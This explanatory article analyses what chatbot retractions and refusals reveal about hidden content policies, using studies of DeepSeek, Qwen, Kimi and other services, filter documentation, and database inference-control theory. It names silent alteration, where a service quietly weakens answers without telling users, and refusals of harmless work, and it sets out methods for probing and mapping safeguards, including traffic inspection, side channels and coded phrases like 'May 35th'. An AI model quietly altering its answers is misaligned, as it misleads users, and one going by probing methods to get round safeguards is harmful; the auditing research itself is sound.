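# What visible retractions and refusals reveal about a model's hidden content policy

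## What is a hidden content policy, and where does a chatbot apply it?

A content policy is the set of rules for what an AI service will not say. Providers publish some of these rules but not others, and the service's behaviour can reveal the unpublished ones. In January 2025, when asked which famous picture has a man with grocery bags in front of tanks, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek named "Tank Man", gave a date in June 1989 and got as far as the word "Tiananmen". Then the answer broke off and, according to PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025), a different message appeared: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

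Other people met the same message on other subjects. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) described it replacing whole paragraphs on human rights violations in Xinjiang, and the German broadcaster DW saw an answer about Taiwan's status disappear seconds after the chatbot had finished it. Removing or replacing text that the user's device has already received is called retraction. DeepSeek's message does not specify a topic or rule, so an observer, meaning anyone outside the provider who tries to infer the content policy from the service's behaviour, has to rely on events like these and must first determine which part of the service produced them.

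### From request to display

A request to a chatbot usually passes through several programs. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a first check, G_i, that reads the user's request, x. If G_i(x) = unsafe, the service refuses and the language model never receives the request. Otherwise the model either drafts an answer, y, or declines to answer. A second check, G_o, reads the draft, and if G_o(y) = unsafe, the service withholds it and refuses. A refusal can therefore come from either check or from the model itself, and the user may get much the same sentence in each case.

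The first check is the input filter, which screens the request before the model answers. It may be a list of keywords or a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. When it blocks a request, the user typically gets a canned refusal, a fixed message that replaces the model's answer. Services differ in how openly they present this. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) describes a pop-up in Baidu's chatbot that suggests a change of subject. DeepSeek shows a refusal without a warning, and users can't tell from the screen alone whether it came from a filter or the model.

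The "request" being filtered can also include more than what the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for Claude users, explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, connected apps and web search results. Text from a website can therefore trigger a rule even if the user's own words would not.

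Many services search the web before answering, which adds another point where a rule can act. The service decides whether to search, often writes its own search terms, and collects results. Baidu's chatbot can stop after announcing the terms but before sending any results. DeepSeek and Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, can stop later, after the results have reached the user's device but before any of the answer has. Kimi's server then also sends an instruction to remove the results. A rule that stops the response at this point plausibly acted on the results, but a check on a draft the server had not yet sent would look the same from outside.

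Next comes the model. Developers first train it to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then reward it for preferred answers, some of which are refusals. What comes out is a generated refusal, one that the model itself composes because of its training or its instructions. The user sees ordinary prose, politely declining. Meyer's article contains a clean example, because it removes the rest of the service. Fortune ran a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 on a laptop, where none of the company's online filters could intervene. The model talked about Tiananmen and about Xi Jinping, but declined to say whether Xi had done anything bad, and answered the same question about Donald Trump. That refusal can only have come from the model. (The laptop version was a different and much smaller model than the online one, so the comparison does not isolate what the online filters do.)

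The output filter acts on the model's answer, while the model is writing it or afterwards. Providers want one because the earlier stages can miss: an innocent-looking question can draw out an answer that breaks a rule, and a disguised request can get past both the input filter and the model's training. What the user sees when an output filter fires varies a good deal, and the variation arises in the last stage, display, where the app or web page decides what to put on the screen. In the services that Ablove and colleagues examined:

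- DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen may show part of the answer for a moment and then swap it for an error message.
- Doubao, from ByteDance, breaks off and adds a stock apology that looks like part of a normal answer.
- Baidu's chatbot can send the entire answer to the user's device while the page displays only a fragment, sometimes a word or two.
- Qwen sometimes flashes a warning and leaves the answer where it is.

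Instead of refusing a flagged request, a service can also pass it to another, usually weaker, model, which is called fallback. According to Anthropic, virology or toxicology questions sent to Claude Opus 5.5 that could serve both good and harmful ends go to the older Opus 5, and requests that look like offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. The reasoning is that the strictness of a safeguard should match what the model could help someone do. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. Some rules have no fallback. For example, the service blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

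### Why text arrives before the verdict

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a long answer takes a while. Most chatbots therefore stream the answer, sending each piece to the user as the model generates it. Users can start reading at once, so the wait feels short.

Streaming makes a chatbot's output harder to filter. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns developers that partial answers may be more difficult to evaluate. In the Tank Man exchange, for example, DeepSeek's answer opened with "The famous picture you're referring to", which doesn't show whether the rest will break a content policy. The filter needs more text to determine that, and in the meantime the provider must decide what to do with the words already generated.

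A service can hold back a chatbot's output until a filter has checked it. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes this as the default mode for the service through which businesses rent OpenAI's models. The system collects text in a buffer, runs the filter on that chunk, and releases it if it passes before starting on the next, so the user receives the answer in chunks. Alternatively, the service can send each token immediately and run the filter alongside. Microsoft calls this asynchronous filtering and guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 150 English words. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers the same two modes, and its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that in the faster mode, the user may receive inappropriate content before the scan finishes.

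Microsoft's documentation includes a sample of the asynchronous mode in which a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The system sends the words one by one, with no moderation result attached. It then sends a message with no new words, reporting a match with protected text in characters 65 to 1,056 of the exchange, and ends the stream. By then, the user's device has already received those lyrics.

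Stopping the stream does not delete the text already shown; the app decides whether to do that. Microsoft recommends that developers using the asynchronous mode consider redacting text after the fact, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial answer that a refusal interrupts. A retraction like DeepSeek's therefore takes two choices, first to display text while a later check could still reject the answer, and then to remove it. Anthropic's streaming interface avoids the second when fallback is switched on, because it leaves the interrupted text in place and a second model continues from it. A developer can avoid the first by waiting for the finished answer instead of streaming it. OpenAI offers an option that returns moderation scores for both the request and the finished answer, and advises developers to review the scores before showing the answer.

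### What a provider can hide

The term "secret policy" covers at least three separate secrets, and a provider can keep any of them while disclosing the others.

The most obvious part of a content policy is the written rule. Chinese regulations, which Ablove and colleagues quote, require AI services to "uphold the core socialist values" and to avoid content that may harm national security. These regulations are public, but a user who receives DeepSeek's "beyond my current scope" reply does not learn how the company interprets them on each topic. Microsoft publishes more detail, defining four levels of severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with example sentences. A slur quoted in a dictionary counts as "low" on the hate scale, and a text denying the Holocaust counts as "medium".

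Even with those definitions, outsiders can't predict what grade a particular paragraph will get, because a trained classifier does the grading. This classifier, the detector, is separate from the rule. Anthropic publishes the names of its refusal categories with a line of explanation for each, and acknowledges in the same table that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger them. The detector, including its mistakes, determines the boundary users run into. An observer who maps refusals is mapping that boundary, and needs a separate argument for any conclusion about the rule.

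A provider can also hide that it applied a rule at all. Silent alteration means changing or weakening an answer because of a rule without telling the user. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that a safeguard on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model left users to infer why an answer had changed, until Anthropic changed this in June 2026. This is probably the worst of the three cases for an observer, who can at least record and count unexplained refusals but may mistake a quietly weakened answer for the model's best effort.

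### Who is looking

How much of this an observer can see depends on their access. An ordinary user sees only the text, any refusal or deletion, and whatever notice the provider chooses to add. Even a clear notice can be misread. After a fallback to a weaker model, Claude's apps keep using that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so the label on a later answer reflects an earlier message and may be unrelated to the latest one.

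Developers see more because they reach the model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's, and the API returns status codes along with the text. In Microsoft's service, a blocked request returns error 400, while an answer that the filter cut short ends with the marker "content_filter" instead of the usual "stop". The error message can also include severity grades. One of Microsoft's samples shows a blocked request marked high for hate, medium for violence and safe for sexual content. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft delivers the answer with a note that it wasn't filtered.

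Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three formats for refusals. A request that fails the input checks produces a 400 error. If a classifier intervenes during streaming, the response is technically successful but has the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", though this can be empty. When the model itself writes the refusal, it arrives as plain text with no code. Developers therefore get good information about the filters but almost none about the rules the model learned in training, which they can notice only by reading its replies.

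As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in the categories where it measures few false alarms. It says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Developers can therefore tell from the price list which detectors the company trusts most, but the charges also make systematic probing more expensive for honest auditors.

Researchers can learn more by inspecting the traffic to their own device. Ablove and colleagues placed a recording tool between their browser and the chatbot's server and decrypted what passed. Such traffic contains fields that the page never displays. Qwen's error messages show whether the block happened at the "input" or the "output" stage. DeepSeek's stream ends in "content_filter" when a filter has intervened, which is unclear to users from the screen alone. Qwen's server also returns topic tags,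 such as "Core Socialist Values", for requests that it lets through. The traffic can also include answer text that the app removed or never showed, and researchers have measured how much of it gets through.

The last kind of observer watches somebody else's connection, perhaps from the same wireless network or from inside an internet provider. Encryption hides the words in both directions, but not when messages pass or, in general, their approximate size. A streamed answer crosses the network as a long series of small messages, while a canned refusal may need only a short burst. A leak like this, through a system's behavior rather than its stated answer, is called a side channel. An eavesdropper who exploits one may learn less about the provider's rules than about the user, who may have asked something the service would not answer.

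## Why does a refusal give away information?

Computer scientists faced this question with databases long before chatbots. A hospital may want to let researchers ask for totals, averages and maximums over its patient records without revealing any one patient's figures. It can put a program called an auditor between the researchers and the data. For each new query, the auditor checks whether the answer, combined with its earlier answers, would expose an individual value. If so, it denies the query. Otherwise it gives the true answer.

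Suppose the database holds five secret numbers, x₁ to x₅, and an attacker asks for the largest. The auditor answers 10, which is safe, since any of the five could be the 10. The attacker then asks for the largest of the first four, and there are two cases:

- If the largest of the first four is also 10, the auditor can answer. The attacker learns only that x₅ is at most 10.
- If it is smaller, the 10 must be x₅. An answer would expose x₅, so the auditor denies the query.

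Only the second case produces a denial, so an attacker who knows how the auditor works can conclude from it that x₅ = 10.

The problem and its best-known remedy come from Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim's *Denials leak information* (2013), the journal version of work first presented in 2005. Kenthapadi (2006) wrote in a Stanford thesis that earlier researchers had overlooked the leak, and that an attacker could use some of those researchers' auditors to expose a large share of the people in a database.

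In one of Nissim's examples, which appears in Shmatikov's lecture *Query Auditing*, a denial reveals three numbers at once. The attacker asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a denial. If the largest were 7, the attacker could not tell which number was the 7, so the auditor could safely answer. An answer would reveal an individual number only if the largest were 5, because three numbers that add up to 15 without exceeding 5 must all be 5.

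A denial can also lead to a breach later, when the attacker combines it with another answer. In a variant of another of Nissim's examples, three numbers lie between 0 and 100, and a breach occurs if the attacker can place any of them within a range one unit wide. The attacker asks for d₁ + d₂, and the auditor denies the query. The sum must then be at most 1 or at least 199, since any other sum would leave a wider range. Next the attacker asks for d₂ + d₃ and gets 50, which looks harmless by itself. But d₂ then cannot be near 100, so d₁ and d₂ lie between 0 and 1, and d₃ lies between 49 and 50. The auditor made two mistakes. It leaked information by denying the first query, and it ignored that denial when it checked the second.

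### Denials that a user could have predicted

The remedy is for the auditor to decide without looking at the secret data. Write q₁, …, qᵢ for the queries so far, a₁, …, aᵢ for the replies, and qᵢ₊₁ for the new query. An auditor is simulatable if its decision depends on these alone:

D(q₁, …, qᵢ₊₁; a₁, …, aᵢ) = "deny" or "answer"

The function D doesn't take the data or the new answer, aᵢ₊₁, as input. The attacker knows all of D's inputs, so they could run D themselves and tell in advance whether a denial is coming. This kind of denial is called simulatable.

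To prove that a simulatable auditor's denial leaks nothing about the data, let X be the set of all databases that fit the replies so far. After a denial, the attacker can rule out every database in X for which the auditor would have answered. With the first auditor, this ruled out the databases with a 10 among the first four numbers. With a simulatable auditor, it rules out none, because D gives the same result for every database in X. The probabilities within X don't change either. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a database x after the denial is its earlier probability times P(deny | x), divided by P(deny). P(deny | x) and P(deny) both equal 1, so the probability stays the same.

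To get this property, a designer can make the auditor deny a query whenever any answer that fits the history would cause a breach, whatever the true answer is. After the first reply of 10, the largest of the first four might be below 10, so this auditor always denies the second query, even when the true answer is 10 and would be harmless. Users lose some safe answers, but the denials give away no information.

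An auditor that decides without looking at the actual values sometimes has to refuse nearly every question. Suppose every value is 0 or 1 and the attacker asks for the sum of two values. The auditor can never answer, because a sum of 2 is always possible and would show that both values are 1. Shmatikov points out that this gives designers a reason to look at the actual values, which is what made refusals leak information. Kenthapadi responded to such limits with a softer definition of a breach, based on probabilities instead of certainties.

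### When the rule itself is the secret

In the database setting, the rule for denials can be public, and only the data is secret. A chatbot provider may want to hide a draft answer that contains, say, instructions for making a nerve agent. It may also want to hide its content policy, such as a list of forbidden political subjects. The database theory applies to hiding the draft but not to hiding the policy.

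An input filter checks only the prompt, so users who know its rule can predict its blocks and learn nothing from them about what the model would have written. An output filter is more like the first auditor, because its decision depends on the answer. When DeepSeek removed its reply about Tank Man, the user had reason to think the draft contained something the service would not allow, either in the part already shown or in what came next.

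An observer who does not know the policy can list every candidate policy that fits the service's behavior so far. A refusal rules out the candidates that would have allowed the request, and an answer rules out those that would have blocked it. If any combination of four topics may be forbidden, there are 16 candidates. If the service applies its policy without error, a question about one topic leaves 8, whether the service refuses or answers. A question rules out nothing only if every remaining candidate would give the same result, in which case the observer could already predict it.

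Simulatable denial, in which users can predict each refusal, therefore cannot protect a secret rule. It protects the draft answer only because users already know the rule. If the provider keeps the rule secret, users can't predict its refusals, and each one they fail to predict reveals part of the rule. Even an input filter, which reveals nothing about the draft, leaks the policy this way. Providers can slow the leak, but doing so makes the service somewhat slower or less useful.

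### Refusing, lying or both

A second line of research, called controlled query evaluation, is about what a system should do when the true answer would expose a secret. In *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, Biskup and Bonatti (2002) organized the field by the form of the policy, whether users know what the policy protects, and whether the system refuses, lies or does both.

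The censor, the program that makes the decision, keeps a log of what the user presumably knows, made up of background knowledge and all the answers so far. Before each reply, it works out what the user could deduce from the log and the new answer. In the simplest version, the policy is a list of potential secrets, which are statements the user must not learn to be true. For example, the user must not learn that "This patient has cancer" is true, but may learn that it is false. The censor is secure if, for every potential secret, there is another possible database in which the secret is not true and which would have produced the same replies.

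*Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup, 2016) illustrates this with a patient, Lisa, who has a broken arm and leg. The user knows that a broken arm means a low workload and that a broken leg means high costs. The policy protects the combination of low workload and high costs. The user asks about the arm, and the censor truthfully confirms the break. When the user then asks about the leg, a truthful "yes" would let the user infer the protected combination.

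If a censor refused to answer only when Lisa's leg was broken, its refusal would confirm the break. A refusing censor therefore tests both possible answers, "broken" and "not broken", and refuses if either would let the user deduce a secret. It would refuse even if her leg were fine. Biskup calls this property instance-independence, and it makes the refusal simulatable in the auditors' sense.

A lying censor checks only whether the true answer would do harm, and if so, gives the opposite answer, so it would reply that Lisa's leg is not broken. The user sees no refusal to reason from, but the censor has to keep its lies consistent, which requires extra lies. Suppose the policy protects two true statements, A and B, and the user asks whether at least one of them is true. Answering yes reveals neither, so a censor that protects only A and B says yes. If the user then asks about A and the censor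 falsely says no, the user can deduce B. To prevent this, a lying censor has to protect "A or B" as strictly as A and B themselves. With a longer list of secrets, it must deny that any statement on the list is true.

Biskup's combined censor lies when only the truth would do harm and refuses when both the truth and the lie would. In the same example, it can truthfully say that at least one of the statements holds. It then refuses the question about A, because "yes" would expose A and "no" would expose B. When users know the policy, this mixture can give them more useful answers than either method alone.

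The closest chatbot counterpart to the lying censor is silent alteration, but the comparison is inexact because a weakened answer may contain no false statement.

### Why "I do not know" can be unsafe

Real databases have gaps, so a truthful system sometimes has to reply that it does not know. That sounds harmless, since it provides no facts. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, showed that a censor must sometimes refuse to admit even this. Their censor never lies, and they assume that the user knows both the policy and the censor's algorithm. The censor first works out which answers would expose a secret, then replies as follows:

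| Answers that would expose a secret | Statement is true | Statement is false | Database does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" and "no" | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Only "yes" | refuse | "no" | refuse |
| Only "no" | "yes" | refuse | refuse |
| Neither | "yes" | "no" | "I do not know" |

The four refusals in the "true" and "false" columns block harmful answers. The three in the last column are there to make those four ambiguous.

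In a variant of their medical example, the policy keeps diagnoses of cancer and AIDS secret, and the user knows that any ill person in the database has AIDS, cancer or influenza. The user asks whether a certain patient is ill ("yes") and whether the patient has AIDS ("no"), which leaves cancer or influenza. The user then asks whether the patient has influenza, and the database has no information on that.

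A "no" would have exposed the cancer by elimination, so the censor has to refuse whenever the true answer is "no". If it refused only then, a refusal would mean "no influenza", and the user would again deduce cancer. The censor therefore also refuses when the answer can't be determined from the database, even though saying so might have done no harm.

In the first row of the table, if the censor refused only when the true answer was "yes" or "no", a refusal would hide which of the two it was but reveal that the database has the answer. Biskup and Weibert construct a case in which that alone is enough to expose a secret. They also prove that three extra refusals are the minimum under their assumptions, so a better design could not avoid losing some harmless answers.

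In Biskup and Weibert's *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (2005), a censor that may lie answers "I do not know" when a truthful "yes" would do harm. If "yes", "no" and "I do not know" would each expose something, the censor has no safe reply. Biskup and Weibert call this a hopeless situation, and the designer must either allow refusals or have the censor protect more from the start. DeepSeek's "beyond my current scope" is a similar cover phrase. It implies a lack of ability, which is hard to believe when the user has just watched the answer appear.

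### If users do not know the policy

The extra refusals protect against users who know what the policy covers. Users who don't know cannot tell which row of the table a refusal comes from, so a censor can refuse less often. Biskup (2000), in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, compared refusal and lying in this situation and found that refusal can protect the same secrets while giving more useful answers. One disadvantage of lying is that the censor must still protect every "A or B".

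The result assumes that the censor must keep the user from learning which of two opposite statements is true, such as "has cancer" and "does not have cancer". Each such pair is called a "secrecy", and the user does not know which pairs the policy protects. "Better" refers to the usefulness of the answers in a very abstract model of an information system. The model does not cover other considerations, such as a provider's wish to avoid embarrassing refusals.

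More importantly for chatbots, the model assumes that the user doesn't know the policy, but does nothing to keep it hidden. Suppose that having chemotherapy implies cancer, but not having it leaves the diagnosis open. A censor that relies on the user's ignorance can refuse to say whether a patient had chemotherapy when the true answer is "yes", and otherwise say "no". This works until the user guesses, as most people would, that a hospital protects cancer diagnoses. From then on, a refusal means "yes". The protection therefore fails against anyone who has worked out the policy, which is what an observer of a chatbot is trying to do.

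Refusal has another advantage for auditing: a user can rely on every answer that a refusing censor gives. Biskup and Weibert note that this matters to doctors and nurses choosing a medication. They see the main disadvantage of refusal as the user noticing it immediately, but that is probably its greatest merit for someone who wants to hold a provider to account.

Many chatbots mix open refusals with less visible changes to their answers, and the theory has least to offer for this combination. Weibert's 2008 thesis, *A framework for inference control in incomplete logic databases*, considered refusal, lying and the combination of both, each with users who know the policy and users who do not. Weibert constructed methods for five of these six cases and proved them secure. The exception was combined lying and refusal when users do not know the policy. Weibert showed that "naive heuristics" cannot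 produce a suitable method for this case, but did not rule out a cleverer one. The thesis therefore provides no ready-made guarantee for a provider with unpublished rules that refuses some requests and silently weakens other answers.

Researchers are still studying how much a censor can safely answer. In *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies*, Bonatti, Cima and colleagues (2025) look for censors that keep answering truthfully for as long as possible.

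### How many bits a refusal can carry

Biskup describes the user's task as inverting the censor, or working back from a reply to the databases that could have produced it. An observer of a chatbot works back from its replies to the policies that could have produced them. One reply can reveal only a limited amount about the policy. Information theory measures that amount in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

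Let R be the policy and S the outcome that the observer sees. The average amount of information that S provides about R is

I(R; S) = H(S) − H(S | R)

H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about the outcome before asking. H(S | R) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the policy. Since H(S | R) cannot be negative, I(R; S) is at most H(S). An outcome with K possibilities has at most log₂ K bits of uncertainty, and reaches that maximum only if all K are equally likely.

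If an observer sees only whether the service blocked a request, there are two possible outcomes, so the observer can learn at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the service streams an answer of up to N tokens and can stop it at any of N positions, there are N + 1 outcomes, counting the one in which it does not stop, and the limit is log₂(N + 1) bits. For N = 200, that is log₂ 201, or about 7.65 bits. An observer can therefore learn several times as much from where an answer stops as from only knowing that a request was blocked. This limit does not count what the observer can also learn from the words already on the screen and the wording of the refusal.

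The denial could reveal the exact value of x₅ because a single surprising outcome can provide more than one bit, even though the average over denials and answers cannot. Suppose each of the five numbers was equally likely to be the largest. After the first answer, the attacker knew that one of them was 10 and only had to find out which. The chance of a denial was 1 in 5, so a denial provided log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, while an answer provided only 0.32. The average was 0.72 bits. With the simulatable auditor, the denial was certain in advance, so it provided no information.

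The limit on how much n observations can reveal is n times the limit for one, so even small amounts of information add up. The number of questions needed to recover a list of topics depends on how close each question comes to its limit, and most fall well short.

The outcomes are rarely equally likely. An observer who is already 95% sure that the service will refuse learns 0.29 bits on average from seeing whether it does, and one who is 99% sure learns only 0.08. The same goes for stopping points. Suppose nine in ten answers run to the end, and the rest stop at any of 200 positions with equal probability. The average information is then at most 1.23 bits, compared with 7.65 if all 201 outcomes were equally likely.

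Services also make errors, and models can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a topic has an even chance of being forbidden. If it is forbidden, the service blocks 80% of questions about it. If it is allowed, the service still blocks 10% by mistake. One question then provides about 0.40 bits of information on whether the topic is forbidden. The rest of the uncertainty in the outcome comes from chance.

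The stopping point can also be less precise than it looks. A filter that checks a 200-token answer in chunks of 50 tokens can stop it in only four places, which lowers the limit to log₂ 5 (2.32 bits). Microsoft's default mode also works in chunks, though not necessarily of that size. In its asynchronous mode, the signal can lag behind the offending text by roughly the length of a 200-token answer, so the last words on the screen may be unrelated to what triggered the filter.

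Finally, some of the information isn't about the policy, because a stop may depend on how the model happened to phrase its draft or on how busy the server was. Repeating a question can help average out such accidents, but each repetition tends to add less than the one before. If a service always refuses a question, an observer learns almost nothing from the eleventh refusal.

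## What do answers that appear and then vanish reveal?

When a chatbot retracts an answer, an observer can compare the text that first appeared with the message that replaced it. Most users only remember the first text, or sometimes have a screenshot of it. Ablove and colleagues recorded both for five Chinese chatbots. Their study, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, is probably the best evidence so far on what retractions reveal.

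### Comparing the screen with the traffic

The team and three experts on Chinese information controls wrote 80 questions that seemed likely to trigger a block. They prepared each question in English, Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong), for a total of 240. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they asked Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen every question five times with web search available, making 1,200 attempts per service.

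A program imitated a human user by typing each question letter by letter, then saved what the page showed. It opened a new chat for each question so that earlier ones could not affect the result. This record alone would have missed many retractions, because the finished page shows only the error message after an answer is retracted. So the team also decrypted the traffic to their own device, pieced the answer together from the stream, and compared it with what the page showed.

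When Qwen was asked "Who is the leader of China?", for example, the device received a complete two-sentence answer that named Xi Jinping and described his position in the Communist Party. But the page showed a message about a connection problem and a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

To find out where a block happened, the researchers looked at the point where it interrupted the usual sequence of question, search results and answer:

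- **Before the search.** An error arrives in place of both the search and the answer. DeepSeek and Kimi send a filter error inside the stream, and Qwen rejects the request before a stream opens. Doubao sends no explicit error, so the team relied on indirect signs: a fixed apology that arrived in one piece as the entire reply, plus a pop-up suggesting another subject.
- **During the search.** Baidu-Chat announces its search terms and then closes the stream without sending results. The team discussed these blocks together with input blocks, because Baidu-Chat uses the question itself as its search term.
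- **After the search.** The results arrive, but none of the answer does. DeepSeek and Kimi then send a filter error. Baidu-Chat sends a refusal all at once, whereas its real answers come in chunks.
- **During the answer.** Some or all of the answer arrives before the block. Baidu-Chat is the odd case here, since its stream finishes normally and only the page cuts the answer short. The researchers ruled out a slow browser by checking that particular questions produced the same cut repeatedly.

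The labels are therefore firmer for DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, which send explicit errors, than for Doubao and Baidu-Chat.

Generated refusals do not count as blocks in this scheme, because they reach the device as ordinary, finished answers. The team found 57 of them, including 36 from DeepSeek.

### How much each service blocked

The table shows how many questions each service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

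| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions at least once, but only 42% of attempts (504 of 1,200). Someone who picked one of these questions at random and asked it once would more likely than not have got an answer. Kimi blocked 32% of attempts and DeepSeek blocked 19%. These percentages don't apply to everyday use, because the experts chose the questions to provoke censorship.

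The services also block at different stages. About 79% of Baidu-Chat's blocks and 62% of DeepSeek's came at the output stage, while Qwen (74%) and Doubao (89%) blocked mostly at the input. Blocks after a search were most common on Kimi, where they made up almost a third of the total. Retractions are therefore common on some services and rare on others, more because of how the services are engineered than because of which subjects are off limits.

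Doubao's low total does not make it the most open of the five, because the count leaves out model-generated refusals and answers that follow the official line. In one of five runs in Simplified Chinese, Qwen described the dismissal of the foreign minister Qin Gang as a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, it cited the official account of the dismissal and reports of an affair. The filters blocked none of these answers, so comparing the text on screen with the network traffic would not flag the one that differed.

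All five companies are subject to the same national regulations, yet their totals range from 14 to 186. The China Media Project found similar variation in 2025 when it asked about the trial of Huang Xueqin and Wang Jianbing on charges of subverting state power. DeepSeek and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 refused to discuss it, while Doubao and Baidu's Ernie gave detailed replies. A refusal by one company is therefore weak evidence of what the Chinese state requires. It mostly reflects how that company interprets the requirement and what systems it has built.

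### Steady at the input, erratic at the output

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input in one run, it did so in all five. Qwen, for example, blocked 33 questions five times each, for a total of 165 input blocks.

Output blocks were much less consistent. Of 349 output-blocked questions, only 29 were blocked that way every time. Only 240 questions were asked, so the researchers seem to have counted a question once for each service that blocked it. Their separate figures for questions blocked every time (13 for Baidu-Chat, 9 for DeepSeek, 8 for Kimi and 2 for Qwen) add up to 32, not 29, but either number is less than a tenth of 349. Kimi's output filter acted 203 times on 82 questions, an average of about 2.5 times in five tries per question.

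One figure in the paper appears to contradict this. Ablove and colleagues list 143 input blocks on 70 questions for DeepSeek, an average of only about two per question. But 143 is 62.2% of DeepSeek's 230 blocks, the same share they give for its output filter, so the number is probably an output count under the wrong heading.

The contrast probably arises because the two filters check different text. An input filter checks the same question every time, so a fixed rule gives the same result. An output filter checks the model's draft, which is newly written for each run, so the result can vary.

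"Who is the leader of China?" shows how this works. Suppose that DeepSeek's output filter blocks any draft containing the name Xi Jinping. Nobody outside the company knows whether that is the actual rule, but it makes the arithmetic simple. If p is the share of drafts that contain the name, then

P(blocked in all five runs) = p⁵

P(blocked at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

A correct answer to this question almost has to include Xi's name. With p = 0.99, the service would block all five drafts about 95% of the time. For a question about Chinese economic policy, perhaps half the drafts would mention Xi. The same filter would then block at least one of five drafts 97% of the time, but all five only 3% of the time. If one draft in five mentions Xi, the chance of at least one block is still 67%, while the chance that all five are blocked is about 1 in 3,000. The filter would therefore look inconsistent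 to someone who sees only the outcomes, even though it blocks every draft that mentions Xi.

The measurements fit this account. DeepSeek blocked the question about China's leader at the output in at least four of five runs in every language. Baidu-Chat did the same with a question about sources of tension between the US and China, where answers tend to mention territorial disputes in the South China Sea. In both cases, it is almost impossible to answer the question without including the sensitive material.

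The variation could also arise because a classifier's grade hovers around the threshold, or because a filter fails under heavy load and lets a draft through. To tell these explanations apart, one could compare the drafts that passed with those that were blocked, using a single question. The variation comes from the model if the blocked drafts share a name or claim that the others lack, and from the filter if near-identical drafts get different verdicts. The team has published its recordings, so other researchers can try this. Those from Baidu-Chat would be especially useful because its server sends the full text whether or not the filter blocks it.

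For an observer, the contrast means that a single answer is worth different amounts at the two stages. If a question gets past an input filter once, it will probably do so again. If an answer survives an output filter once, the next draft may not. (How many runs it takes to be confident is a statistical matter, and five is not many.)

### A rule about words or a rule about subjects?

Because input blocks are so steady, differences between them are informative. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. In English, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, though it usually answered both in full in either Chinese script.

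The pattern looks more like separate lists or separately trained detectors for English and Chinese than a single filter that recognizes subjects in any language. A company could also want different rules for different audiences. Either way, an auditor who tested Qwen only in English would have a poor idea of what it blocks in Chinese.

Four services agreed on two questions in both Chinese scripts: what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and what "May 35th" means. "May 35th" is a coded way to write June 4, the date of the massacre. The words have no political content of their own, so an input filter that catches them must contain something specific to the code. An observer can therefore infer that somebody anticipated this way around the rule or trained a detector on examples that included it.

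Whether a provider blocks the question or the answer is a poor guide to how seriously it takes the subject. Kimi blocked "Who is the leader of China?" at the input in Simplified Chinese but not in Traditional Chinese, while DeepSeek usually accepted the question and blocked the answer. Of the 30 questions whose answers were most often blocked, six were blocked at the input on another service.

In February 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested the input filters of the same four services from public wireless networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The filters treated each question the same way in all three places. The researchers concluded in their conference slides that the services export Chinese censorship to users abroad, including in the United States. They did not test from mainland China, where the rules could be stricter.

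### What the withheld text shows

When an output block interrupted DeepSeek or Qwen, the draft already on the device was on average nearly as long as a complete answer. Kimi's drafts were noticeably shorter.

An answer that appears and then vanishes is good evidence of which component refused. If the model wrote several paragraphs on a subject, it was able to discuss it and did not refuse on that occasion, so a later check must have removed the text.

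The text is much weaker evidence of what triggered the check. The slides show the whole of one request to Qwen about mass surveillance in China. Search results from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review appeared first, followed by the draft, a few words at a time. It described a mobile app that the authorities use in Xinjiang, arbitrary detentions of Muslims, and criticism from human rights groups. It stopped partway through a sentence about security cameras in cities, and then the error appeared.

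If the filter acted instantly, the mention of cameras triggered it. That seems unlikely, given what the draft had already covered. More probably, the filter lagged and reacted to an earlier passage or to several passages together, though one draft isn't enough to tell.

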